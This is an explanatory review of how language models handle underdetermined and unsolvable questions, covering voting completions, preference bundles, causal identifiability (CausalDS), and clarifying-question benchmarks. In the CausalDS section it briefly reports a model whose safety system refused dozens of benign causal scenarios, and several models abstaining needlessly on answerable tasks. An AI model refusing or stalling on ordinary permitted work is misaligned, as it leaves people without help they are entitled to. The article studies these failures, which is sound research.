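The three complete ballots give Ben 5 points, Ana 4 and Cleo none. On each of the two incomplete ballots, Cleo could be first, second or third, but in each case Ana gets at least one more point than Ben. Ana therefore finishes at least one point ahead of Ben. Cleo can get at most 4 points and Ana gets at least 6, so Ana wins in all nine completions.

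If we had worked out each candidate's range separately, as we did for the clinical scores, we might have missed this. Ben cannot win, even though his possible range of 5 to 7 points overlaps with Ana's range of 6 to 8. Ana gets only 6 points if both voters put Cleo first, but that leaves Ben with 5. Ben gets 7 only if both put Cleo last, which gives Ana 8.

Now suppose the fifth voter puts Ana above Cleo and forgets Ben instead. The ballot is as complete as before, but Ben could now be first on it. If the fifth voter puts Ben first and the fourth puts Cleo last, Ben wins by 8 points to 7. If the fifth voter puts Ben last, Ana wins, so the question of who won is now underdetermined.

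Voting researchers call a candidate who wins in every completion a "necessary winner" and one who wins in at least one completion a "possible winner". *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) credits these ideas to a 2005 paper by Konczak and Lang. In the first version of our election, Ana is a necessary winner. In the second, Ana and Ben are both possible winners and nobody is a necessary winner. *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information* (2023) points out that this can easily happen.

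Even in a large election, we can find out whether Ana is certain to win without listing all the completions. For each rival, we fill in every incomplete ballot in the way that most helps that rival against Ana, and check whether the rival overtakes her. *Computing the Extremal Possible Ranks with Incomplete Preferences* (2020) notes that efficient methods exist for every voting rule that gives candidates points for their places on each ballot.

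A different kind of problem has no solution even though every ballot is complete. Suppose we want a candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way vote, and three voters rank the candidates as follows:

- Ana, Ben, Cleo
- Ben, Cleo, Ana
- Cleo, Ana, Ben

Ana beats Ben by two votes to one, Ben beats Cleo and Cleo beats Ana, so the right answer is that no candidate beats both of the others. It would be wrong to reply that there isn't enough information, because more information couldn't change this result.

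### Preferences that don't settle the question

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four models on both kinds of problem, using ranked lists and markets rather than elections. The models, all now superseded, were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Most results come from about 30 questions of each type.

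In one task, the model had to use someone's ranking of single items to decide which of two bundles the person would prefer. Suppose you rank pizza first, followed by sushi, salad and soup. You should prefer pizza and salad to sushi and soup, because you rank pizza above sushi, and salad above soup. But the ranking doesn't settle whether you would prefer pizza and soup to sushi and salad, because that depends on how much you like each item.

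With lists of 50 items, the models were nearly always right when the ranking determined the answer. When it didn't, they reported this at most 20% of the time, and often never. They usually chose the bundle that contained the most preferred item, even when that item was alone and the other bundle had 20 items. Few replies presented this rule as an assumption. When Hosseini and colleagues gave credit for those that did, the models' scores rose by at most 17 percentage points.

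The prompt's wording may have contributed to these errors. Models were supposed to answer "Can't decide" if there was "no preference", but the person may well have a preference that can't be inferred from the list. A multiple-choice version had a clearer option, that there was not enough information to decide, but three of the four models still almost always chose a bundle.

A second task listed 150 comparisons among 100 items, such as "A is preferred to B" and "B is preferred to C". We can tell which of two items the person prefers only if a chain of comparisons leads from one to the other. The table shows how often the models were right. For the questions that could be answered, the chains were of length nine.

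| Model | No chain: free reply | No chain: multiple choice | Chain: free reply | Chain: multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

As with the model families in GeomRel, different models made opposite errors on the same material. In its free replies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always gave an answer when no chain linked the two items, usually by comparing how many other items each one beat or lost to. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b missed most of the long chains and concluded that the items couldn't be compared, so their high scores on questions without a chain aren't good evidence that they had checked for one. They had no trouble with chains of length three, so the problem was probably an incomplete search rather than general caution.

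The multiple-choice format included abstention as an option, and its effect varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped giving unsupported answers but began abstaining on most of the determinable questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro got everything right, another exception to the supposed trade-off.

For the bundles, Hosseini and colleagues also tried a general warning that preferences may not imply an answer. Correct abstention rose from 0% to 80% for GPT-5.2, but its accuracy on determinable comparisons fell from 100% to 43%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct abstention rose to 93% and accuracy on determinable comparisons fell to 47%. They conclude that the warning moved the error without removing it, which is slightly too harsh. Before the warning, GPT-5.2 answered every comparison. If its new mistakes were all needless abstentions, it then abstained on 80% of the underdetermined comparisons and 57% of the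 determinable ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent.

Worked examples helped most models, but only on the kind of question they illustrated. When asked about an item missing from the person's list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained correctly 97% of the time after seeing examples of missing items, and never after examples about bundles. In ClinDet-Bench, the examples came from a different scoring system, but the same calculation worked for every system, whereas a missing item and a pair of bundles have to be checked in different ways.

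### Problems with no solution

Hosseini and colleagues used markets with ties to study problems with no solution. In one task, the model had to find a "super stable" pairing between two groups, meaning that no two people from different groups who aren't partners would both be at least as happy with each other as with their current partners. Such a pairing doesn't always exist. For example, if two students and two tutors don't care whom they work with, then however we pair them, each student and the other student's tutor would be just as happy together, so no pairing is super stable.

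The prompt told the models to return an empty answer if there was no solution. With ten people in each group, GPT-5.2 found a super-stable pairing in 87% of the markets that had one, and correctly reported that there was none in about two-thirds of the others. With 30 people in each group, it was right about 97% of the markets without a solution, because it gave up on nearly every market of that size. It failed to return a usable pairing in 93% of the markets that had a solution, and it never found a correct one.

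GPT-5.2 never explicitly reported that there was no solution to any of 180 unsolvable problems, from this task and two similar ones, when the prompt didn't mention that the answer could be empty. When the prompt did mention this possibility, it proved that some of these problems had no solution.

The results were different when the models chose from a list of solutions that ended with "None of the above". No model chose this option when a correct solution was on the list. When every solution was wrong, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" 61% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59%, gpt-oss-120b 56% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%.

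Writing and running programs let GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 try every possible arrangement in small markets, and they correctly identified whether a solution existed in nearly every problem. Programs did not help with underdetermined bundle comparisons, where every answer was still wrong because the models wrote the same assumption about the most preferred item into their code.

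## Causal questions that the data cannot answer

A question about cause and effect can be underdetermined even when the data table has millions of rows and no gaps, because different causes can produce exactly the same table. This makes the problem harder to notice than a missing blood test or an incomplete ballot.

### Same data, different effects

Suppose we record two variables, X and Y. In half of the rows both are 0, and in the other half both are 1. We want to know the effect of X on Y, meaning how much the chance of Y = 1 would change if we stepped in and set X to 1 instead of 0. At least two models fit the data:

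- A coin flip sets X, and X sets Y. If we force X to change, Y changes too, so the effect is 1.
- A coin flip that nobody recorded sets both X and Y. If we force X to change, Y stays the same, so the effect is 0.

Each model is a completion, and the two give different answers. Collecting more rows won't help us choose between them, because both models predict the same rows. To distinguish them, we could run an experiment in which we set X ourselves and see whether Y changes. *Diffusion-Based Causal Representation Learning* has a similar example with continuous variables.

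A quantity that the data can't fix in this way is unidentifiable. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* gives the general definition, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Let V be the variables we observe. A quantity Q is identifiable within a class of models if, for any two models M₁ and M₂ in the class,

Q(M₁) = Q(M₂) whenever M₁ and M₂ give V the same distribution.

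The class of models represents what we are willing to assume. If we know that X and Y have no common cause and that Y doesn't affect X, we can rule out the second model, and the effect must be 1. Researchers usually write such assumptions as a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to everything it affects directly.

### When the data are enough

A common cause is much less of a problem if we can observe it. In the invented example below, doctors give a treatment mostly to severely ill patients, who are less likely to recover anyway.

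| | Treated patients who recover | Untreated patients who recover |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Severe illness | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All patients | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

The bottom row makes the treatment look harmful. But it raises recovery by 10 percentage points in mild cases and by 10 in severe cases. To adjust for severity, we take the difference within each group and average the differences according to the size of the groups:

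effect = Σ P(z) × [P(recovery | treated, z) − P(recovery | untreated, z)],

where z is the severity. If severity is the only common cause, the effect is 10 points. Someone who had only the bottom row could not tell whether the treatment helped or harmed.

Adjustment also requires both treated and untreated cases in each group. In the coin example, recording the hidden coin would not have been enough, because X matches the coin in every row.

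The effect of X on Y can sometimes be identified even when a hidden cause affects both. Suppose X affects Y only through a variable M, which we observe, and the hidden cause doesn't affect M. We can then use the front-door method, which combines the effect of X on M with the effect of M on Y among cases with the same X. If X raises the chance of M by 50 percentage points, and M raises the chance of Y by 40, then X raises the chance of Y by 0.5 × 40, or 20 points. *Do-calculus enables estimation of causal effects in partially observed biomolecular pathways* notes that an effect is identifiable if either this method or ordinary adjustment applies. A model that abstained whenever it noticed a hidden common cause would therefore sometimes abstain needlessly.

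### How CausalDS works

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, July 2026, revised October 2026) tests whether models can tell these situations apart. A program first draws a causal graph and selects which variables to hide. A language model then gives the variables realistic names and writes a short story that mentions every arrow, and a separate check compares the story with the graph. The program then chooses formulas for the arrows and uses them to generate a data table. In many tasks, it replaces some columns with noisy measurements.

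The model receives the story and usually the table, and it can write and run programs. Some tasks ask whether an effect is identifiable, and others ask for its size. Prompts that ask for the size instruct the model to return an empty value if the effect is not identifiable.

Two software packages, DoWhy and y0, determine which effects are identifiable. Given the graph, they try to rewrite the effect as a formula that uses only the observed variables, like the weighted average above. For average effects, the standard algorithm is complete, meaning it fails only when two models fit the graph and the data but give different effects. The correct answer therefore doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the story. When the effect is identifiable, the hidden formulas also give its true size.

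A model scores 0 if it gives a number for an unidentifiable effect or abstains on an identifiable one. If it gives a number for an identifiable effect, a separate part of the scoring measures how close that number is to the effect's true size.

### Irrigation and soil erosion

In one example, farmers irrigate when they have a sufficient subsidy and permeable soil. Both irrigation and the soil's permeability affect erosion. Nobody has recorded the permeability, so it is a hidden common cause. The subsidy is unrelated to the soil and affects erosion only through irrigation, so it is what economists call an instrument.

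An instrument is useful, but it doesn't settle the question here. Suppose 100 farms get the subsidy and 100 don't, and half of each group has permeable soil. Only the 50 subsidised farms with permeable soil irrigate. Erosion occurs on 40 of the subsidised farms and 30 of the others. The subsidy therefore led 50 farms to irrigate and increased the number with erosion by 10, so irrigation raises the risk on permeable soil by 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percentage points.

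No farm with impermeable soil irrigates, so we can't tell from the data what irrigation would do there. The average effect across all farms is 10 points if irrigation would do nothing on impermeable soil, and 20 points if it would do the same as on permeable soil. Both possibilities fit the data. If 10 of the 50 subsidised farms that don't irrigate have erosion, the effect on impermeable soil could be anything from −20 to +80 points, and the average across all farms anything from 0 to 50.

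One of the tasks asks which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the average effect across all farms. A model can list variables, answer that the effect is identifiable but not by adjustment, or give the correct answer, which is that the effect is not identifiable. Each of the 12 models tried the task three times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, GPT-5.5 was right twice, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was right once. Seven others, including Claude Opus 4.8, called the effect identifiable every time.

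Leban and colleagues print the reasoning of six models. All six understood the graph and saw that adjustment wouldn't work, so their mistakes came later:

- Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that the effects were linear, which would make irrigation equally harmful on every farm. The story doesn't mention this, and the task included no data to check it against.
- Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, worked out that the subsidy reveals the effect only on farms that respond to it. It then guessed that the test's author wanted the other answer, because "the problem might not be that nuanced".
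- Qwen 3.6 35B confirmed that the subsidy was a valid instrument and stopped there, without asking whose effect an instrument reveals.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same mistake at first. It changed its answer after identifying that farmers irrigate only if they have both the subsidy and permeable soil, which contradicts a linear model.

Kimi's guess resembles the pupil's assumption that an exam problem must have a solution. That assumption usually holds for published causal studies. In the real-world sources that Leban and colleagues used to design the test, 99.6% of the effects were identifiable, so they had to add unidentifiable ones.

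### The leaderboard and the two errors

There are two exams. The "realistic" exam has 100 tasks, in proportions based partly on real studies. The "hard" exam has 200, with noisier data and more unidentifiable effects. Each model took both exams three times.

On the realistic exam, GPT-6 Astra had a pass rate of 96.1%, while most other leading models had between 67% and 81%. The pass rate covers only about 34 of the 100 tasks. Sixteen of these have an unidentifiable target, and the other 18 are various tasks with a definite answer, such as whether an effect is positive or negative. If a model needlessly abstains on a task that asks for a number, the grader counts that as a failure, which slightly raises the number of tasks covered. Accurate estimates don't affect the pass rate.

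Most models got nearly all of the 18 definite answers right, so the pass rate mainly reflects how well they handled the 16 unidentifiable targets. The table separates the two errors. We estimated the percentages in the last three columns from the published rates.

| Model | Pass rate, realistic exam | Unsupported answers, realistic exam (16 tasks) | Unsupported answers, hard exam (56 tasks) | Needless abstentions, hard exam (144 tasks) |
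|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 4% | 0% | under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 40% | 35% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 23% | 13% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 40% | 50% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 50% | 10% | 3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 54% | 24% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 48% | 15% | under 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 66.7% | 65% | 49% | 2% |

GPT-6 Astra made almost no errors of either kind. On the realistic exam, models rarely abstained needlessly, and none did so more than about twice per run.

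The order of the other models in the pass-rate column means little, because a different set of 100 tasks could easily move a score by 15 points. Fable 5.1's pass rate on the realistic exam understates its ability, because its provider's safety system blocked some of the stories and the grader counted each refusal as a failure. Some of its "unsupported answers" may also have been refusals. Before assembling the hard exam, the researchers tried 686 candidate scenes on Fable 5.1 and excluded the 67 that it refused. Fable 5.1 had the second-highest pass rate on that exam, 85.4%, behind GPT-6 Astra's 90.4%.

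### Where each error occurs

The models had difficulty judging what the graph allows, but they rarely misread the stories. They listed the arrows in a graph perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts, and three of the six failures were refusals by Fable 5.1.

Most of the unsupported answers came from tasks built around an instrument. Across both exams, the models wrongly treated an effect as identifiable 796 times. Of these errors, 502 were on instrument tasks, and another 243 were on tasks with a more complicated graph that contained a similar variable. The models did much better when the task instead offered two imperfect measurements of the hidden common cause. On the hard exam, ten of the 12 models correctly abstained on more than 92% of those tasks. The instrument errors probably occurred because textbooks present instruments as a way to deal with hidden common causes, and many models did not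 check whether the method could identify the effect they were asked about.

Needless abstentions were most common in scenes that call for the front-door method. In one scene, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.5 and a third model abstained in all three attempts, while six others always gave a number. GLM 5.3 argued that the hidden common cause made the effect impossible to identify. That would be true if ordinary adjustment were the only option, but the front-door method can identify the effect despite the hidden cause.

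Correct abstention rates also varied with the type of question. On the hard exam, Claude Opus 4.8 abstained correctly on 88% of unidentifiable targets when asked about identifiability, but on only 52% when asked to estimate an average effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates were 79% and 36%. This resembles the gap that Ahn and colleagues found between recognising a faulty question and objecting to it. However, the two groups of tasks used different scenes, and the identifiability group had a larger share of the easier ones with two measurements. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 83% and 92%.

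A task that used fossil reserves as an instrument gives clearer evidence of the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that the reserves alone did not identify the average effect, then calculated it anyway by assuming that the effect was the same everywhere. The reserves were also a weak instrument, explaining only 0.6% of the variation in the treatment. The calculation divides by the change in treatment that the instrument produces, as we divided by 50 farms above. When that change is this small, a small error in the data can greatly change the result.

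On the hard exam, a typical attempt that wrongly treated an effect as identifiable used 116,000 tokens, compared with 26,000 for a correct abstention. In the wrong attempts, the models had often run a complete statistical analysis of a quantity that the data could not determine.

Most models were also inconsistent. Five tasks in the realistic exam asked about identification and had an unidentifiable target. Qwen 3.6 35B got each one right at least once in three attempts, but only one right every time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got four right at least once and none every time. A single correct abstention is therefore weak evidence that a model can reliably recognise an unidentifiable target.

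### Changing the story

If a model reasons from the graph, it should give the same answer when the story changes but the graph and the numbers don't. Leban and colleagues tested this with ten problems, each told through four stories. Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 35B tried every version once.

Most answers barely changed. On several problems that required a calculation, Kimi's estimates matched to at least ten digits across all four stories. The largest changes were in whether a model answered.

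One problem was presented as four different stories, and in each the causal effect could not be identified from the data. Kimi's answers were correct for all four. Qwen's were correct for three, including one about hypothermia and one about arrests, but it labeled the effect identifiable in the fourth, which was about rainfall and wildfires. The hidden common cause in that story was the true rainfall, and the researchers had only rain gauge and satellite readings. Qwen's answer treated these readings as an adequate substitute for the true rainfall.

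Adjusting for the readings removes only part of the influence of rainfall, because two places with the same readings can have different amounts of rain. A statistical method called proximal causal inference can sometimes recover an effect from two such measurements, but it needs an extra assumption about how much information the measurements contain. Qwen neither stated nor checked that assumption.

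Leban and colleagues interpret the switch as a sign that the story led Qwen to an inference that the graph didn't support. Qwen's written argument fits this explanation because it relied on the gauges and satellites. But the other three stories also had two measurements of a hidden cause, and Qwen tried each version only once. On the hard exam, Qwen gave the wrong verdict on about 38% of tasks with this structure, so one error in four attempts could have happened without the story's influence.

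In another problem the front-door method would have worked, but both models abstained on the same two of the four stories. Leban and colleagues argue that this agreement can't be due to chance variation between runs. That claim is too strong, because if each model had abstained on two stories at random, they would have matched one time in six. A stronger test would repeat each version many times and include more models. The researchers also checked whether the models did better when a story used a more familiar cause and effect, but the results were inconclusive.

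The irrigation and rainfall cases show how a plausible assumption can take the place of evidence. Models filled in likely test results in the clinical cases, but here they filled in assumptions about how the world works, such as that irrigation has the same effect on every soil or that the rainfall readings are accurate. These assumptions are harder to notice than an invented number because they can look like ordinary statistical technique. They may be true, but the story and the data can't confirm them.

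### What the synthetic scenes leave out

The grader recognises only two kinds of answer, a definite one and an abstention. A range, such as 0 to 50 points in our irrigation example, would be correct and more useful than declining to answer, but Leban and colleagues would count it as an unsupported answer. They also give no credit for proximal causal inference, even if a model states the extra assumption. The test therefore partly measures whether a model follows the test's rules about which assumptions are allowed. Some prompts state these rules, including one that tells the model not to assume that an effect is the same for everyone.

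An effect that is identifiable from the graph can still be nearly impossible to estimate from the table. In one scene, almost every case was treated across half the range of the common cause, and almost none were treated across another tenth. Adjustment compares treated and untreated cases with similar values of the common cause, so the models had to extrapolate. The true effect was 0.42, but reasonable methods gave estimates from 0.11 to 0.82, and six of the 12 models were close in some attempts and far off in others. A careful analyst might decline to give a number, but the grader would count that as a needless abstention.

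The models were often too confident in such estimates. Across both exams, only 39% of their 95% confidence intervals for effects contained the true value. Most of the others were centred close to the true value but were too narrow. A model can therefore judge correctly that an effect is identifiable and still misstate the uncertainty of its estimate.

Each CausalDS story mentions every variable in the graph, including the hidden ones, so a model can assume that any cause the story leaves out doesn't exist. Real studies are also harder because nobody provides such a list. In the treatment example, we would need medical knowledge to decide whether severity was the only common cause, and doctors might disagree. A model that did perfectly on CausalDS could still give an unsupported answer in a real study by overlooking a common cause that nobody had mentioned. The CausalDS paper notes that no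 human study has checked whether its stories and data are realistic.

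## Asking for the missing fact or stating an assumption

CausalDS accepts only a definite answer or an abstention, but people who leave something out of a request usually want a more helpful reply than "cannot be determined". A model that notices the omission can abstain, ask for the missing fact, answer conditionally ("if A, then B"), or assume a value and say so.

### Four ways to respond

Suppose someone asks how much paint they need to give the walls of a 5 by 4 metre room two coats, but doesn't mention the ceiling height. A litre covers 10 square metres, and we can ignore the doors and windows. The walls are 18 metres long in total, so if the ceiling is h metres high, the job takes 18 × h × 2 ÷ 10, or 3.6h litres.

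| Response | Example | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | "I can't work this out without the ceiling height." | Nobody can supply the height in time, and a wrong number would be costly. A program might use it to order a custom colour that the shop won't take back. |
| Ask | "How high is the ceiling?" | The asker is there and can easily find out. |
| Answer conditionally | "9 litres if the ceiling is 2.5 metres high, or 10.8 if it is 3 metres." | There are only a few possibilities, and the asker can tell which one applies. |
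| Answer on a stated assumption | "About 9 litres, assuming a 2.5 metre ceiling." | One value is much more common than the others, and a mistake would be cheap, as in a rough budget. |

Conditional answers become unwieldy when several facts are missing. Three unknown facts with three possible values each produce 27 cases. Clarifying questions also take up the user's time. Tsvilodub and colleagues, who count a clarifying question as a form of abstention, argue that models should abstain only in critical cases rather than whenever a request leaves something out. Some tests already account for this. One described in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) penalises models both for asking too much and for failing to ask when they should.

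Asking is better than assuming when p × L is greater than c, where p is the probability that the assumption is wrong, L is the loss from a mistake and c is the burden of answering the question. Suppose one room in ten has an unusual ceiling height, and a mistake wastes £30 of paint. Assuming the usual height then wastes £3 of paint on average. Asking makes sense if the user is standing in the room with a tape measure, but perhaps not if they would have to drive across town to measure it. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* always ranks a question above the other responses, so it would reward asking in both cases.

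### Choosing the right question

A question helps only if it asks for the right fact. QuestBench, which Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT released in 2025, tests whether models can identify that fact. Each problem consists of variables and constraints, and knowing the value of one more variable would be enough to determine the target.

In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and we want to know how many she has left. If she started with x₀ eggs and ate x₁ = 1, the number left is y = x₀ − x₁. The model can ask for x₀, ask for x₁ or reply that it needs no further information, but only asking for x₀ is right.

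The logic problems describe an imaginary person called Alice. Here is a small one in the same style:

- If Alice is smart, she is jittery.
- If Alice is jittery and worried, she is pleasant.
- If Alice is pleasant, she is worried.
- If Alice is strange and jittery, she is stubborn.

We know that Alice is smart, and we want to know whether she is pleasant. The first rule implies that she is jittery, so we don't need to ask about that. Asking whether she is strange might let us infer that she is stubborn, but neither property determines whether she is pleasant. The right question is whether she is worried. If she is, the second rule implies that she is pleasant, and if she isn't, the third implies that she is not.

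A good question must settle the target whatever the reply is. Without the third rule, asking whether Alice was worried would no longer qualify, because a yes would still settle the target but a no would leave it open.

The real logic problems are much larger, averaging 38 properties and 48 rules. The planning problems involve stacks of blocks. Suppose the goal is to put block A on block B, but we don't know whether block C is on top of A. We need to ask, because if C is there, we have to move it first. If we only lack the position of a block that isn't in the way, the shortest plan is the same wherever that block is. Li and colleagues included determinable problems of this kind, for which the correct choice is "No questions needed".

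The other two sets use school mathematics, once as word problems and once as equations. The problems average only 3.5 variables. The table shows results for four models with an ordinary prompt and for a simple program that searches the links between variables to a depth of ten steps.

| | Logic | Planning | Equations | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
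| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |
| Search program | 99.8% | 93.9% | 100% | 100% |

Li and colleagues ran these tests between June 2024 and March 2025, so all four models are now outdated. They summarise the logic and planning results as 40–50%, but only the best models reached that range. Even so, the models weren't choosing at random. Random guessing would take about six attempts on average to find a correct choice in a logic problem, and 18 or 19 in a planning problem.

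### Solving the problem but asking the wrong question

The models might have chosen badly because they couldn't solve the problems even with all the facts. To check, Li and colleagues restored a missing fact, asked the models to solve the completed problems, and then looked only at the problems a model had solved.

When prompted to reason step by step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 5,176 of the 7,500 planning problems, but it chose the right question for only 43.4% of those. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved 4,273 and chose the right question for 53.8% of those. Both models could therefore use the missing fact in many problems where they failed to identify it.

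The logic results are weaker evidence, though the gap looks even larger. GPT-4o passed the check on all 1,150 logic problems and chose the right question for 27.4%. But the completed problems have yes-or-no answers, and a model passed if it got at least one completed version right, so many of the passes could have been lucky guesses. Even Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, passed on 1,101 problems, while choosing the right question for only 0.1%.

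*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, a follow-up from August 2026, provides better evidence. It includes new logic problems in the same style, some with one fact missing. Qwen3.5-27B, an open Alibaba model, solved all of these problems when given every fact. When told that exactly one fact was missing, it identified the right one only 47% of the time. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, at its high reasoning setting, also solved them all when given every fact, but identified the missing fact only 32.5% of the time.

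GPT-5 identified the missing fact in 58.5% of these problems and Gemini 3 Flash in 78%. We can't compare these scores directly with the earlier ones, because the new problems rule out alternative questions that would also settle the answer. Newer models are now available. In the follow-up, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash made almost no errors on equations with one missing value. The follow-up has no planning problems, so it doesn't show whether models have improved at those.

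A poor first question matters less when the model can keep asking. In a version of the logic test that allowed several questions, GPT-5 always obtained the missing fact, but it averaged about two questions per problem when one was enough.

### When "not sure" is an option

Li and colleagues also mixed complete problems with underdetermined ones, and told the models to answer "not sure" when a fact was missing. In the planning set, 41.8% of the problems were underdetermined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "not sure" to 4.6% of all the problems in that set, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to 1.4% and GPT-4o to 0.7%. Even if every "not sure" was correct, Claude gave unsupported answers to at least 89% of the underdetermined problems, and GPT-4o to at least 98%.

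Li and colleagues suggest that the planning problems were so difficult that the models couldn't recognise their own uncertainty and guessed instead. The mathematics results are consistent with this. When Claude reasoned step by step about the equations, its F1 score for "not sure" was 97 out of 100, compared with 15 for planning. But difficulty can't be the only factor, because Claude's planning score rose to 32 when the prompt included four worked examples.

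Models that were better at noticing that a fact was missing were not much better at identifying it. The rank correlation between the two abilities was about 0.1 for logic and planning, and between 0.26 and 0.29 for mathematics. An answer of "not sure" is therefore weak evidence that a model could ask for the right fact.

### Asking in its own words

QuestBench lists the possible questions, so the model never has to phrase one. *MIRA-Math* (Al Bateh and Saab, 2026) requires the model to write its own. Each of its 2,310 problems lacks one fact, which the model has to request from a second model that has been given only that fact. In one type of problem, each term of a sequence depends on the previous two, but the second term is missing. The second model gives the value if asked for the second term, but declines if asked for help with the sequence.

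Al Bateh and Saab found that some models requested the right fact but then made a calculation mistake, while others never obtained the fact. A test that scored only the final answer would not distinguish these failures. A model might also make a reasonable request and still not obtain the fact, because the second model, which judges whether requests match, might reject it.

A model can also lack a rule rather than a value. *A Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs' Ability to Request Missing Information* (Shen, 2025) describes a test developed at Georgia Tech that removes a necessary condition from mathematics problems. In one example, a function follows the rule f(x) = f(x − 2) + 3, and f(2) = 4, so f(4) = 7 and f(6) = 10. The altered problem omits the rule and still asks for f(6).

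Without the rule, f(6) could be any number. For instance, f(x) = 2x and f(x) = x² both give f(2) = 4, but the first gives f(6) = 12 and the second gives 36. The model should ask for the rule, because there are too many possible functions for a conditional answer to be useful and no reason to assume one of them. In a June 2025 post, Shen found that models tended to make an assumption and answer directly, which led to completely wrong answers. The models Shen tested are now outdated.

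### How often models ask unprompted

In most of these tests, the instructions make clear that the model may ask for information. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tests whether models ask when nobody has suggested it. It uses 1,000 factual questions from an existing collection, AmbigQA, and 575 of them have more than one reasonable interpretation, often because they omit a date or place. For example, the date when *MasterChef Junior* started in 2018 depends on the country.

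Ten models, most of them old, first answered the questions normally. In a separate test, they judged whether each question was ambiguous. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | Judged ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
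| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

No model asked for clarification on more than 5% of the ambiguous questions, and refusals were even rarer. Su and Cardie conclude that the models often recognise ambiguity but don't act on it.

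The results support the second half of this conclusion better than the first. Qwen2.5-14B classified 69.7% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but also 68.2% of the clear ones, so it barely distinguished between them. GPT-4.1 did better, but it still classified more than half of the clear questions as ambiguous. If these models had asked for clarification whenever they classified a question as ambiguous, they would have asked many needless questions.

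The test may also have discouraged useful replies. Su and Cardie describe the task as answering each question "directly" and counted only clarifying questions and refusals as signs that a model had noticed the ambiguity. A reply that gave the start date for each country would count as a direct answer, even though it is a good conditional answer. The published rates therefore don't show how often the models silently chose one interpretation.

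Small differences between the models may not be meaningful, because some of the labels that the judge model, GPT-5-nano, gave the replies contradict each other. By its labels, GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, never refused and asked for clarification 0.3% of the time. This implies that at least 99.2% of the replies were answers without a clarifying question, but GPT-5-nano labelled only 91.7% that way.

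When Su and Cardie also supplied Wikipedia passages with the questions, most models asked even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treated the passages as a sign that the question was answerable, and did not use them to look for other interpretations. But the passages helped nine of the ten models distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. The share of ambiguous questions that GPT-4o judged ambiguous fell from 80.3% to 62.4%, but the share of clear questions it judged ambiguous fell further, from 61.9% to 35.8%.

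### Can a reply be correct, unbiased and useful?

Some questions can't be settled by looking up a fact. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (Venugopal, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to say which of two students should receive a scholarship. Student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, while Student B has an average of 8.7 and severe need.

Suppose the student with the stronger claim on grades gets 1 point and the other gets 0, and likewise for need. If grades have weight α and need has weight 1 − α, A scores α and B scores 1 − α. A wins if α is more than a half and B wins if it is less, but the request doesn't specify α.

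Venugopal argues that no reply to such a request can have all three of these properties:

- It is correct, meaning that it follows from the premises.
- It is unbiased, meaning that it doesn't prefer one answer unless the premises justify the preference.
- It is decisive, meaning that it gives one of the possible answers.

A decisive reply must name student A or student B. If the premises favour neither, naming one is biased. It is also incorrect, because neither name follows from the premises.

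Venugopal compares this to the CAP theorem, a result about databases stored on several computers. If the computers lose contact, one that receives a request must either refuse it or risk returning outdated information.

The reasoning is valid under these definitions, but it doesn't produce a real trilemma, in which we could have any two of the three properties. When the premises favour neither student, the only choice is whether to be decisive. A decisive reply is both biased and incorrect, while replying that the request gives no rule for weighing grades against need is both unbiased and correct.

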